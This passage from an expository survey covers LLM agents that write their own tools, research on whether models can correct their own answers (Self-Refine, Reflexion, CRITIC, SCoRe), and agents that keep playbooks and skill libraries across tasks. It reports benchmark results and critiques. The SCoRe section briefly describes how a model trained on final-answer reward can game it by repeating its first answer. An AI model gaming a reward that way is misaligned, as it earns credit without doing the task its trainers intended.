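where |*L*ₜ| is the size of the library at problem *t* and *λ* sets the price of each extra tool.

With GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model by then, the method answered 45% of the questions in SciBench, a set of university-level science problems, compared with 37% for the best competing method. The agent used 41% of its tools at least ten times on SciEvo, but only 5% on SciEval. Lu and colleagues had built SciEvo with their own method, so the 41% figure probably makes the method look better than it is.

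Li and colleagues at Yunjue Technology also began with an empty library. Their agent needed only 97 tools to work through the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam. When they moved that library to two other sets of questions, the agent wrote no new tools. Using Gemini 3 Pro and a fresh library for each test, the agent scored 73.5% on DeepSearchQA and 65.0% on FinSearchComp, 16.9 and 15.1 points above the baseline. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam was only 2.2 points, perhaps because better tools help less when the reasoning is the hard part.

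A full agent differs from a bare model in more than its tool library, so a separate comparison on 200 questions is more informative. GPT-5 scored 40.0% when it wrote new Python code for each need and between 47.5% and 51.5% with a tool library that grew over time. About 18% of the one-off programs failed to run, compared with less than 1% of calls to library tools. The one-off code also used several times as many tokens per call, and Li and colleagues suspect that the extra text and error messages disrupted the model's later reasoning.

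### Checking the tools themselves

Li and colleagues chose to improve the agent's tools because a program either runs or fails with an error, which gives a clear signal without human help. But a program can run and still return the wrong answer. Two benchmarks from 2026 test the tools directly.

*Tool-Genesis* gives a model a written description of what users need and asks it to design and program an MCP server. The model must decide which tools to offer and what inputs they should take. The benchmark covers 86 existing servers with 508 tools. It checks whether the model's server starts and lists its tools properly, whether the interfaces match the originals, and whether the tools pass prepared unit tests. It then has a fixed small model, Qwen3-14B, attempt tasks with the new tools, and measures its success relative to what it achieves with the originals.

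Each model worked in two ways. It either wrote everything in one attempt, or had up to ten steps in which it could run its code and repair it. The results for two of the stronger models were:

| Measure | GPT-5.1, one attempt | GPT-5.1, with repair | Gemini 3 Flash, one attempt | Gemini 3 Flash, with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server starts and responds | 75.9% | 94.1% | 14.0% | 97.7% |
| Interface match (out of 1) | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.91 |
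| Unit tests, relaxed | 28.1% | 42.1% | 8.4% | 44.8% |
| Unit tests, strict | 16.1% | 24.6% | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Success on tasks | 37.2% | 60.4% | 10.3% | 58.1% |

Running the code nearly eliminated servers that didn't start, because a crash produces an error message the model can act on. Logic errors were much harder to remove. The highest score on the strict tests, which include unusual and invalid inputs, was Gemini 3 Flash's 25.5%. Some of these failures may be unfair, because a model that had to invent the interface could have chosen a reasonable design that didn't match the tests. Task success rates avoid that problem, but by that measure the best model's tools were still only about 60% as useful as the originals. Newer models may well do better, as the strongest ones tested date from 2025.

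EvolveTool-Bench examines what happens when an agent keeps its tools. *Beyond Task Completion* (Kaliyev and Maryanskyy, 2026) arranges the tasks into sessions of eleven with a shared tool library. Each session starts with three warm-up tasks that come with ready-made tools, followed by two that need new tools and two that could reuse them. Later tasks require the agent to combine tools, return to an earlier task after the library has changed, and handle awkward inputs.

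In tests of several ways of creating tools, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, completed between 29% and 36% of the tasks that a program could check. It completed 34% without any new tools, and none of the differences was large enough to rule out chance.

In a repeat of the experiment, they saved 222 of the tools the agent had written and ran each one on inputs the agent had never seen. Of these tools, 215 got every input wrong. The tests could be passed, since hand-written solutions scored full marks on all of them, and one tool by the same model also scored full marks. Most of the bad tools did not simply crash. On awkward inputs, they returned wrong values without crashing about half the time.

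The agent could still complete tasks with such tools because a task often requires just one call, on an input like the example the agent saw when it wrote the code. A tool for decoding a file format might work on that example but misread every other file. In a separate trial with a Claude Sonnet model, one session scored 95% even though a decoding tool from that session failed on every unseen input.

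Reuse can therefore spread mistakes. With tools written in a single attempt, the agent reused an existing tool 54 times, 36 of them in tasks it failed. But an agent limited to the ready-made tools also failed two-thirds of the tasks in which it used them, so the difficulty of the tasks probably explains much of this failure rate. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy give no separate success rate for tasks that return to an earlier job, so it is unclear how often a growing library breaks things that used to work.

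These results are hard to reconcile with the gains that Li and colleagues found, but the agents were building very different tools. The Yunjue agent's most used tools search the web, fetch a page and evaluate a formula. A tool of this kind that works once will usually work again. Many of the EvolveTool-Bench tasks involve unfamiliar file formats with detailed rules, so a tool that works on one example may still fail on others. The Yunjue agent also used much stronger models.

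### Access, permissions, descriptions and tests

An agent can write a correct program for reading a payroll system and still be unable to use it until someone issues a password. Benchmarks mostly avoid this problem. *Tool-Genesis* excludes servers that need outside credentials, so its results are weak evidence of how agents would perform inside a company, where most useful systems require credentials.

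People also set limits on how new code can run. The agent in *Live-SWE-agent* could take at most 250 steps and spend at most $3 on each problem. Lu and colleagues ran their agent's code in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes can do little damage, and stopped programs that ran too long. They also read through the whole library before publishing it to check for anything dangerous, such as information that could help someone make a toxin.

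Agents can write descriptions for the tools they build, but the people who run existing services normally write the descriptions for those services. Toolformer also relied on people to choose its five tools, write the example calls and decide which texts were worth searching for places to use each tool. The only automatic check was whether a tool's result helped the model predict the next few words.

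Tests are the hardest of these to automate. Search-R1 and ReTool both needed questions with known answers. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving from Tool User to Creator via Training-Free Experience Reuse*, go furthest in automating the checks on new tools. Their agent writes a tool and its test together, and a second model reviews the code before the tool enters the library. But if the agent has misunderstood the task, its test is likely to repeat the mistake, and the second model may not detect it.

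People wrote the tests in EvolveTool-Bench before the agent made any tools, so the tests could expose wrong tools. But when Kaliyev and Maryanskyy ran their hand-written solutions against the tests, they found two entries that no tool could have passed, and repaired them.

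## When a model reviews and corrects its own answers

The hand-written tests in EvolveTool-Bench caught errors that the agent had missed in its own tools. In self-reflection, the model has to look for such errors itself. Whether its second attempt is better depends largely on what new information it receives after the first. In intrinsic self-correction, the model revises its answer without external feedback, so it has no new information.

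### Self-Refine

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, ran one model with three prompts. The first prompt gets an answer, the second gets a criticism of that answer, and the third gets a revised answer. For a task *x*, the criticism of answer *y*ₜ is

*f*ₜ = *M*(*p*₂, *x*, *y*ₜ)

and the next answer is

*y*ₜ₊₁ = *M*(*p*₃, *x*, *y*₀, *f*₀, …, *y*ₜ, *f*ₜ)

where *M* is the model and *p*₂ and *p*₃ are the second and third prompts. The third prompt includes all the earlier answers and criticisms, so that the model is less likely to repeat a mistake. The loop runs for at most four rounds. In one example, the model wrote a program that added the numbers from 1 to *n* one at a time. Its criticism called this slow and suggested the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2, which the revised program used.

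This loop receives no outside input while it runs, but people wrote the prompt examples that showed the model what useful criticism looks like. The quality of the criticism made a large difference on some tasks. When ChatGPT had to rewrite a text to reverse its sentiment, it scored 43.2 with specific criticism, 31.2 with generic criticism and 0 with none.

GPT-4's revised dialogue replies beat its first replies in 74.6% of head-to-head comparisons. The share of programs that the model sped up rose from 27.3% to 36.0%, but its accuracy on mathematics problems rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. A wrong solution can look consistent throughout, and ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of the mathematics answers. When an outside source told the model which answers were wrong, its mathematics accuracy rose by more than 5 points.

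### Reflexion

Self-Refine edits a single answer, whereas *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) has an agent start the task again after it fails. An evaluator scores each attempt. If an attempt fails, the model reads the trace and the score and writes a short reflection on what went wrong. The agent then tries again with that reflection in its prompt.

One ALFWorld task was to examine a mug with a desk lamp. The agent picked up the mug, went looking for a lamp elsewhere, and failed. In its reflection, it wrote that it should have found the lamp first and noted which desk it was on. On the next attempt, the agent went to that desk, took the mug and switched on the lamp. It kept at most three reflections, all about the same task. Later systems also use such notes on other tasks.

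The evaluator's information came from a different place in each experiment:

| Task | Source of the success signal | Result in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, household chores | The game reported success, and a hand-written rule detected loops and attempts of more than 30 actions | 130 of 134 tasks solved over 12 trials, a gain of 22 points |
| HotpotQA, multi-step questions | Comparison with the correct answer | GPT-4 with search rose from 39% to 51% |
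| HumanEval, short Python programs | Tests that the model wrote and an interpreter ran | GPT-4 rose from 80.1% to 91.0% |
| MBPP, short Python programs | Tests that the model wrote and an interpreter ran | GPT-4 fell from 80.1% to 77.1% |

The HumanEval score was a record at the time. The score fell on MBPP because the model wrote weak tests, and the agent stops and submits a program once it passes them, even if the program is wrong. Of the programs that passed the model's own tests, 16.3% were wrong on MBPP, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval.

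Shinn and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed, using 50 hard Rust programming problems. GPT-4 alone solved 60%. With reflection but no tests it solved 52%, because it could not tell whether a program already worked and made harmful edits. With tests but no reflection it solved 60%, and with both it solved 68%. Each 8-point difference is only four problems, but the pattern makes sense, because the tests showed that something was wrong and reflection helped the model work out what to change.

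After four trials on WebShop, the simulated shopping site, the Reflexion agent had not improved and its reflections were unhelpful, so Shinn and colleagues stopped the experiment.

### The dispute over the early gains

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked why a model that can recognise a wrong answer would give it in the first place. They noticed that some earlier experiments, including Reflexion's on HotpotQA, had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. A right first answer was therefore safe, while a wrong one got further tries. Huang and colleagues ran the procedure both ways, with up to two rounds of revision:

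| Model and test | First answer | Revised, stopping once correct | Revised twice without that signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

CommonsenseQA is a multiple-choice test with five options per question, so the stopping signal alone can raise accuracy considerably. Suppose a program replaced each wrong answer with a random pick from the remaining options. It would fix a quarter of the wrong answers on the first retry and a third of the rest on the second, or half in total. That would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached by reflecting.

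Some first prompts also left out part of the task. In one Self-Refine experiment, the model had to write a text using 20 to 30 given words, but the first prompt didn't make clear that it had to use all of them. The criticism prompt then had the model identify missing words. With these prompts, revision raised ChatGPT's coverage of the words from 44.0% to 67.0%. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirement in the first prompt, coverage was 81.8% before revision and 75.1% after.

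Revision also requires extra model calls, which a developer could use to generate independent answers instead. In self-consistency, the model answers the same question several times and a program takes the most common answer. With nine responses per question on GSM8K, self-consistency scored 88.2%, while a debate among three copies of the model scored 83.0%.

In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) applied similar objections to the wider literature. They asked whether each study gave the model the same advantages when writing its first answer as when revising it. For example, a model that can use a search engine to check an answer should also have one when writing it. They found no major study up to May 2024 in which a model, prompted to criticise its own work, improved its answers to general tasks under fair conditions.

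Kamoi and colleagues found exceptions where checking is much easier than answering. For example, a model's list of politicians born in New York may contain errors, but the model can check each name separately. They also accepted the evidence that models revise well when they get reliable feedback, including Reflexion's results on games and code. In their view, the hard part is producing that feedback.

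### When revision pays

Suppose the first answers have accuracy *a*. Revision repairs a wrong answer with probability *p* and damages a right one with probability *q*. Wrong answers make up 1 − *a* of the total, so repairs add (1 − *a*)*p* to the accuracy, while damage subtracts *aq*. The change is

Δ = (1 − *a*)*p* − *aq*

and revision improves accuracy only if

*p*/*q* > *a*/(1 − *a*).

When half of the model's first answers are right (*a* = 0.5), revision raises accuracy if it is more likely to repair a wrong answer than to damage a right one. At *a* = 0.9, it has to be more than nine times as likely. Out of 1,000 answers, 900 are then right and 100 wrong. If revision damages 2% of the right answers, it loses 18, so it must repair more than 18 of the wrong ones to raise accuracy. At *a* = 0.99, a repair has to be more than 99 times as likely as damage.

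The stopping signal in the early experiments set *q* to zero, so revision could not lower the score. A good test keeps *q* close to zero. If a check flags wrong answers with probability *d* and right answers with probability *f*, and the model revises only flagged answers, then *p* = *dr* and *q* = *fs*, where *r* is the chance that a revision repairs a wrong answer and *s* is the chance that it damages a right one. A unit test that never fails a correct program has *f* = 0, so *q* is zero even if the model would often damage right answers by revising them.

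### Feedback from tools

Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *CRITIC*, had the model check its answers with tools before revising them. For factual questions it wrote search queries and read the results. For mathematics it first wrote a program, then received the program's output or error message. It used this evidence to write a criticism and a new answer, for up to three rounds on the factual questions. The results for ChatGPT were:

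| Test | First answer | Revised without the tool | Revised with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigNQ, factual questions | 51.8% | 55.2% | 62.0% |
| TriviaQA, factual questions | 72.9% | 73.5% | 75.1% |
| HotpotQA, multi-step questions | 32.7% | 33.1% | 40.3% |
| GSM8K, mathematics | 72.5% | 77.0% | 78.2% |

Search accounts for most of the gain on factual questions, but the first answers came from a model that had no search engine. A fairer test starts from ReAct answers, which already use search. In that test, CRITIC raised scores from 52.0% to 60.4% on AmbigNQ and from 63.7% to 75.5% on TriviaQA, but lowered them from 39.1% to 37.9% on HotpotQA. On GSM8K, most of the improvement remained without the program's output, which counts against the view that intrinsic correction never works. An older GPT-3.5 model got worse on the same problems without the output and better with it.

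Gou and colleagues also ran the GSM8K test with revision of the wrong answers only, and ChatGPT reached 83.9%, compared with 78.2% when right answers could be revised too. These scores imply that revision corrected about 41% of the wrong answers and, as a rough estimate, changed about 8% of the right answers to wrong ones. The first rate is about 5 times the second, well above the 2.6 times needed to break even at that starting accuracy.

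*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a larger comparison, found a similar divide for Reflexion. The results are averages over several models, with about 100 questions per test. Reflexion without tools lowered accuracy on five of six tests, including from 86.5% to 67.6% on GSM8K, but with tools it raised accuracy on all six.

Self-Refine, however, improved all six scores without any tools. Its largest gain, from 18.6% to 40.7%, was on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each question has four options, so the first answers scored below the 25% expected from random guessing. On GSM8K, Self-Refine reached 91.7%, but asking for step-by-step reasoning in the first prompt gave 92.0%. Much of the improvement was probably due to weak first answers.

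### Training a model to revise

Kamoi and colleagues noted that training could also make revision work, though many of the methods they reviewed needed over 100,000 examples of feedback, often written by people or by a stronger model. SCoRe, published in 2024 by Aviral Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, instead trains a model on its own attempts. The model answers a problem, is told to look for errors, and answers again. A program compares the answers with the correct one and turns the result into a reward.

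If training rewards only the final answer, the model can learn to give its best answer first and then repeat it, which earns the reward without any revision. SCoRe therefore trains in two stages. The first stage rewards a better second answer while keeping the first answer close to what the original model would have written. The second stage rewards both answers, with a bonus when the model corrects a wrong first answer and a penalty when it changes a right one to a wrong one.

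Before SCoRe training, Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell from 52.6% to 41.4% when it revised its answers. After training, revision raised its accuracy from 60.0% to 64.4%. Revision improved mainly because the model spoiled fewer correct answers. The share of all answers that it changed from right to wrong dropped from 15.8% to 1.4%, while the share that it changed from wrong to right grew only slightly, from 4.6% to 5.8%.

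A model trained with SCoRe revises its answers without outside help, but its training required problems with known answers. By 2026 developers were also training general-purpose models to reflect on their answers, so many models now check their working before the user sees a first answer.

### A test on newer models

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) published the most detailed recent evidence for intrinsic correction in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*. They tested five models on six benchmarks, and the models revised their answers without tools, access to the correct answers or human comments.

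One benchmark was Boolean satisfiability (SAT), in which the model must set variables to true or false so that every clause in a formula holds. A clause such as "A or not B" holds if at least one of its parts is true. Finding a solution can take a long search, but checking one takes a single pass through the clauses. The others were BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), which covers many kinds of reasoning; multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam; and the word games Wordle, Hangman and Codenames. In Codenames, the model gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words and away from others.

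For SAT and the word games, the model answered, then reviewed and revised its answer in a single step. For BBEH and Humanity's Last Exam, it wrote a separate criticism before revising. Each benchmark had between 200 and about 900 items. Stav and colleagues set the models to give their most probable output each time. They tested right-or-wrong results with McNemar's test, which compares the number of repaired answers with the number of damaged ones. For the games, they used paired t-tests and Wilcoxon signed-rank tests, which use the change in score on each game.

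In the results below, a dagger marks a statistically significant gain. The figures are percentages except for Wordle and Codenames, which have their own scoring.

| Model | SAT | BBEH, open answers | BBEH, multiple choice | Humanity's Last Exam | Wordle | Hangman | Codenames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.62 → 64.96† | 17.04 → 25.67† | 27.75 → 26.50 | 9.50 → 12.50 | 0.018 → 0.003 | 34.17 → 35.83 | 1.178 → 1.215 |
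| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.64 → 93.59† | 28.75 → 31.92† | 35.00 → 34.50 | 11.00 → 13.50 | 0.307 → 0.365† | 42.92 → 43.75 | 0.990 → 0.889 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.63 → 92.74† | 35.34 → 46.99† | 39.00 → 42.75† | 13.50 → 20.00† | 0.039 → 0.060 | 42.50 → 51.67† | 0.950 → 1.030 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.68 → 82.91† | 38.20 → 43.40† | 42.00 → 47.75† | 16.50 → 23.50† | 0.088 → 0.275† | 46.67 → 48.75 | 1.198 → 1.289† |
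| Gemini Pro | 97.00 → 100† | 80.88 → 82.30† | 84.00 → 85.07 | 34.16 → 35.40 | 0.423 → 0.437 | 55.83 → 58.33 | 1.890 → 2.068† |

Scores rose in 31 of the 35 comparisons, 19 of them significantly. Chance alone would produce one or two significant results in 35 tests. The last row combines two models because Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro Preview during the experiment and Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced it for Humanity's Last Exam, Wordle and Hangman.

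The break-even formula explains much of the variation. On SAT, Mistral Large corrected about half of its wrong answers and changed only 6% of its right answers to wrong ones. On multiple-choice BBEH, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected about 20% of its wrong answers (12.75% of all answers) and changed about 38% of its right answers to wrong ones (13.25% of all answers). The ratio of the first rate to the second was just below what it needed to break even.

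A model's score can also rise even when its judgement is very poor. DeepSeek gained 6.5 points on Humanity's Last Exam although it changed 63% of its right answers to wrong ones. It had so few right answers at first that correcting 17% of its wrong answers outweighed the losses.

Gemini Pro had little room to improve and gained only 1 to 3 points on each of the right-or-wrong benchmarks. Stav and colleagues suggest that such a model may already correct itself while reasoning towards its first answer. At Codenames, Claude Haiku changed its clue in 98.7% of turns, so it was hardly selecting which clues needed changing, and its performance fell.

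To find out which tasks suit revision, Stav and colleagues had two other models rate the 23 kinds of BBEH task for how easy they are to check. Tasks rated easier to check had larger average gains in accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.65, where 1 would be a perfect match). Tasks that required more reasoning also gained more (0.54). Accuracy rose by 16.2 points on logic-grid puzzles and fell by 4.3 on film recommendations, where there is little to check. The correlations were mostly weaker for individual models, and the correlation with ease of checking was statistically significant for three of the five.

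The SAT result is open to the kind of criticism Huang and colleagues make. The first prompt asked for an assignment that satisfied every clause, while the revision prompt also told the model to check the clauses one by one. Stav and colleagues ensured that the second prompt added no information about the task, but a first prompt with the same checking instruction might have achieved much of the gain. They also didn't compare revision with majority voting using the same amount of compute. A few lines of ordinary code can check a SAT answer perfectly, so a practical agent would have no reason to rely on the model's own review.

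Self-correction can fail even when answers are easy to check. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24, so checking an answer takes one short calculation. In *Beyond Output Critique*, Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that one round of Self-Refine lowered the score of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason, from 84.7% to 52.0%. The round changed 5.1% of all answers from wrong to right and 37.8% from right to wrong. GPT-4o's score rose from 17.3% to 33.7%.

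Wan and colleagues developed a method in which the model restates the task's variables and constraints before it tries again, instead of criticising its answer. DeepSeek-R1's average score over five tests rose from 69% to 72% with this method, but fell to 61% with Self-Refine and 55% with Reflexion. The researchers were comparing Self-Refine with their own method, so they may not have found the best prompts for it. None of the three methods gave the model outside feedback, so the form of the review evidently matters too.

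### Do stronger models make deeper mistakes?

Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, reported an "accuracy-correction paradox", in which the most accurate of three models corrected the smallest share of its mistakes. On 500 mathematics problems, DeepSeek's chat model got 94% right and corrected 16.7% of its errors. GPT-3.5 got 66% right and corrected 26.8%, while Claude 3 Haiku got 70% right and corrected 29.1%. Li attributes this to strong models making few arithmetic slips, which leaves mostly deeper errors, such as misreading the problem.

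The evidence for this is thin. DeepSeek made only 30 errors and repaired 5. At GPT-3.5's rate, it would have repaired 8. The 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek's repair rate runs from 6% to 35%, which includes the rates of both weaker models. The models also classified their own errors as shallow or deep, even though the study was also testing their ability to find errors.

The figures from Stav and colleagues don't show a consistent paradox either. Dividing the repaired answers by all the wrong ones gives these repair rates:

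| Benchmark | Gemini Pro, the strongest model | The other four models |
|---|---|---|
| SAT | 100% (about 7 errors) | 50% to 74% |
| BBEH, open answers | 9% | 14% to 24% |
| BBEH, multiple choice | 25% | 12% to 27% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 16% | 10% to 19% |

Only the open BBEH answers fit Li's account. High starting accuracy is enough to explain why strong models gain little, since a model that is right 94% of the time can gain at most 6 points. At DeepSeek's repair rate, revision would have added at most one point, and changing just over 1% of the right answers to wrong ones would have cancelled that gain.

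Li showed that detecting an error and repairing it are separate abilities. GPT-3.5 identified 82% of its wrong solutions as wrong but repaired only 27%. Claude 3 Haiku identified 10% and repaired 29%, presumably because solving a problem again sometimes gives the right answer. Li tested only wrong solutions, so a model that called every solution wrong would have scored 100% for detection, but in practice it would have turned many right answers into wrong ones.

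Small models can fail to correct an answer even when they are told it is wrong. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) gave models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters their own wrong solutions and the correct answers. Each model wrote a hint that didn't reveal the answer, then tried the problem again with only the hint. Accuracy rose by just 4.4 points on average, even though it could not fall, because the models retried only the problems they had got wrong. Many of the hints were too general or contained faulty logic.

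### The self-correction blind spot

Another explanation is that models can find the errors but tend not to look for them in their own text. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) uses the term "self-correction blind spot" for a model's failure to correct an error in its own output that it would correct in someone else's. Adding the word "Wait" after the error often prompted a correction. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data, in which written demonstrations seldom show someone making a mistake and then fixing it.

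In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested how much the label on a statement affects whether a model rejects it. They inserted a false statement, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into the part of the prompt that holds the model's own reasoning, then told the model to check its reasoning. In other runs, they also repeated the statement, character for character, as a user message, a tool output or an entry in the agent's memory. Another model judged whether the reply explicitly rejected the statement.

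The experiment covered twelve combinations of model and subject, with 30 tasks in each. In ten of them, at least one outside label significantly raised the rate of explicit rejection, by between 23 and 93 percentage points. Llama 3.3, for example, never rejected the false arithmetic in its own reasoning, but rejected it in 87% of cases when it also appeared as a memory entry. Repetition explains little of this increase, since repeating the statement under the model's own label raised the rate by only 7 points in a control run with another model. General warnings that the reasoning might contain errors also raised the rate much less than the outside label did.

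Relabelling the false statement had a much smaller effect on accuracy, and that effect was not significant. The models often calculated the right final answer without mentioning the statement. An explicit rejection can still help another agent or a person who reads the trace, but it does not make the agent better at its task. The blind spot therefore cannot be the main reason revision failed to raise accuracy in the earlier experiments.

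The experiment also skips the hardest part of self-correction, which is finding the error. Chen and colleagues inserted the false statement themselves, so they knew which one to relabel. An agent that has just written a page of reasoning would first have to work that out. If it relabelled every line as someone else's work, it might start rejecting correct ones. The main experiments didn't test for this, because they included only false statements.

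## Keeping lessons and skills from one task to the next

The notes that a Reflexion agent writes about a failure help it only with further attempts at the same task. To use experience on a different task, an agent has to save some of it in a reusable form and retrieve it when needed. Agents save experience as programs, written advice, or packages that contain both.

### Voyager's library of programs

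*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that plays Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft better tools from them. The agent has no fixed goal beyond discovering as many different things as possible. GPT-4 proposes each task based on the current state of the game and a list of earlier successes and failures. In response to a second prompt, it writes a short program for the task, such as one that crafts a stone shovel. When the program runs, the game reports any problem, such as needing two more planks to make a stick, and GPT-4 revises the program. After four rounds without success, the agent moves on to another task.

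A separate GPT-4 call checks the state of the game to judge whether the task succeeded. If it did, the agent saves the program in a library with a written description. Software converts each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. For a new task, the software finds the five programs whose embeddings match best and puts them in the prompt. New programs can call old ones, so a program for making an iron pickaxe can reuse existing code for mining wood.

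To measure what the library was worth, Wang and colleagues moved the agent to a new world with an empty inventory and gave it four tasks it had never seen, with three runs of each. The figures are the average number of prompting rounds the agent needed:

| Task | With the library | Without the library |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | 19 | 36 (one of three runs failed) |
| Golden sword | 18 | 30 |
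| Lava bucket | 21 | 27 |
| Compass | 18 | 26 |

Voyager's library mostly saved time, since the agent completed 11 of its 12 runs even without it. The library also helped a different agent, AutoGPT, which failed all 12 runs on its own but completed 4 with it.

The quality of a skill library depends heavily on the check that decides what enters it. When Wang and colleagues removed the success check, the agent discovered 73% fewer kinds of item. Checking is fairly easy in Minecraft because the inventory shows whether the agent has a new sword, but the model still sometimes failed to recognise that a piece of spider string meant the agent had beaten a spider. People had also supplied the basic commands for mining and crafting, and the software that described the game world in text.

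### ACE and its playbook

Many useful lessons are not programs. For example, an agent that has missed half of a user's songs might learn that the music app returns its results one page at a time. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, ACE, that collects such lessons in a growing text called a playbook. The agent's prompt includes the playbook for every task.

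ACE uses the same model in three roles. The generator attempts a task and notes which playbook entries helped or misled it. The reflector reads the trace and works out what went right or wrong. The curator turns these findings into short new entries, which ordinary code adds to the playbook. The code also removes entries that nearly repeat others. Each entry has an identifier and two counters, so the music lesson might look like this: "[app-07] helpful 3, harmful 0. Keep requesting pages until one comes back empty."

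Editing the playbook one entry at a time prevents a failure that Zhang and colleagues call context collapse. In Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier method, the model rewrites all its notes after each task. In one run on AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated everyday apps, the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens and accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored with no notes. A bad update in ACE can add a false lesson, but it leaves the other entries in place.

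ACE produced large gains on AppWorld. These are averages of four success measures, all with the model DeepSeek-V3.1:

| Method | AppWorld score |
|---|---|
| Agent without a playbook | 42.4% |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 46.0% |
| GEPA, a prompt optimiser | 46.4% |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet, learning during the test | 51.9% |
| ACE, learning during the test | 56.1% |
| ACE, after practice tasks without correct answers | 57.2% |
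| ACE, after practice tasks with correct answers | 59.4% |

Most of the gain came from keeping a playbook at all. A simpler version with no separate reflector and only one pass through the practice tasks still scored 55.1%.

The AppWorld agent hardly needed the correct answers because the apps' error messages already gave it external feedback. On FiNER, a test of labelling items in financial reports with one of 139 types, a wrong label produces no error message. ACE raised accuracy on FiNER from 70.7% to 78.3% when the reflector saw the correct answers, but only to 71.1% when it did not. When ACE learned during the test without the answers, accuracy fell to 67.3%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that misleading signals can fill a playbook with false lessons. They also point out that some tasks need little advice, such as the Game of 24, where a single reusable rule may be enough.

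*Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) replaces ACE's fixed routine of generating, reflecting and curating with a procedure that an agent evolves along with the notes. It reports higher accuracy than ACE on the training tasks with 4.8 times fewer rollouts.

### Why a failed score may not show what to learn

*The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents* (Hu, 2026), a Carnegie Mellon master's thesis, reported a less favourable result for this idea. Hu studied agents that meet each task only once, as they often would in real use, where actions such as sending an email can't be undone. Hu built two variants of ACE in which the part that writes the playbook also kept its own memory from task to task. One built up this memory beforehand by retrying tasks. Neither variant reliably beat the corresponding ACE-style baseline on AppWorld. In an experiment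 with a smaller model, the variant with memory wrote a much longer playbook and did worse.

Hu then tested ACE on Toolathlon, a harder benchmark with more varied tools, and found no consistent improvement over agents that learned nothing between tasks. AppWorld's tasks are related and repeatedly use the same apps, so a lesson about the music app will probably be useful later. Varied tasks offer fewer chances to reuse a lesson, but the experiment could not show whether this explained the result.

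Hu used an automated procedure to audit 74 Toolathlon tasks, chosen because agents often failed them, by comparing the agents' traces with the benchmark's internal files. The audit found problems in the benchmark itself for all 74 tasks, but found an agent mistake supported by the evidence for only 35. Because of how the tasks were chosen, these figures don't show how common the problems are in Toolathlon as a whole.

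Such problems can do more harm to an agent that learns than to one that doesn't. Suppose the leap-year test in the delivery-date example lists 2 March as the right answer when it should be 1 March. A correct program then scores 0, and a reflector that relies on the score will look for a mistake that isn't there. It might save the lesson "Leave out 29 February when counting delivery days", which produces the test's wrong date. The agent may then get other leap-year orders wrong too, whereas an agent that doesn't learn would lose only one mark.

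A score of 0 can also result from unclear instructions or a service outage. Even when the agent caused the failure, the reflector has to work out from the trace which step went wrong. If it picks the wrong step, the agent keeps the mistaken lesson as an instruction for later tasks.

### Agent skills and SkillsBench

A playbook takes up space in the prompt whether or not the current task needs it. Agent skills, a format that Anthropic introduced in October 2025, take up little space until they are needed. A skill is a folder with a file called SKILL.md, which contains a name, a short description and instructions. The folder may also hold scripts, templates and reference documents. At the start of a task, the agent loads only the names and descriptions of the installed skills. If a skill looks useful, the agent loads its instructions and opens the other files as needed. The same folder works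 in several companies' agents.

Both people and agents write these folders. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted about two million in public collections, though some appear in more than one. The typical instruction file is about 1,200 tokens long.

SkillsBench measures whether skills help. Its June 2026 version has 87 tasks from eight fields, such as finance, natural science and cybersecurity, and a program checks every result. Each task comes with skills that people selected or wrote. Li and colleagues ran 18 combinations of model and scaffold on every task, three times with the skills and three times without. The average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%. They also express each gain as a share of the headroom:

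*g* = (pass rate with skills − pass rate without) / (1 − pass rate without)

By this measure, skills closed about a quarter of the gap to a perfect score.

All 18 combinations improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 points. Natural science tasks gained 28.8 points and mathematics tasks 9.7, perhaps because models learn less about specialist laboratory procedures in training. The skills lowered the average result on 13 of the 87 tasks, in some cases because the skill prescribed a complicated procedure where a simple one would have worked. Tasks with the longest skill documents gained only 0.7 points, but there were only five, and they may have differed in other ways.

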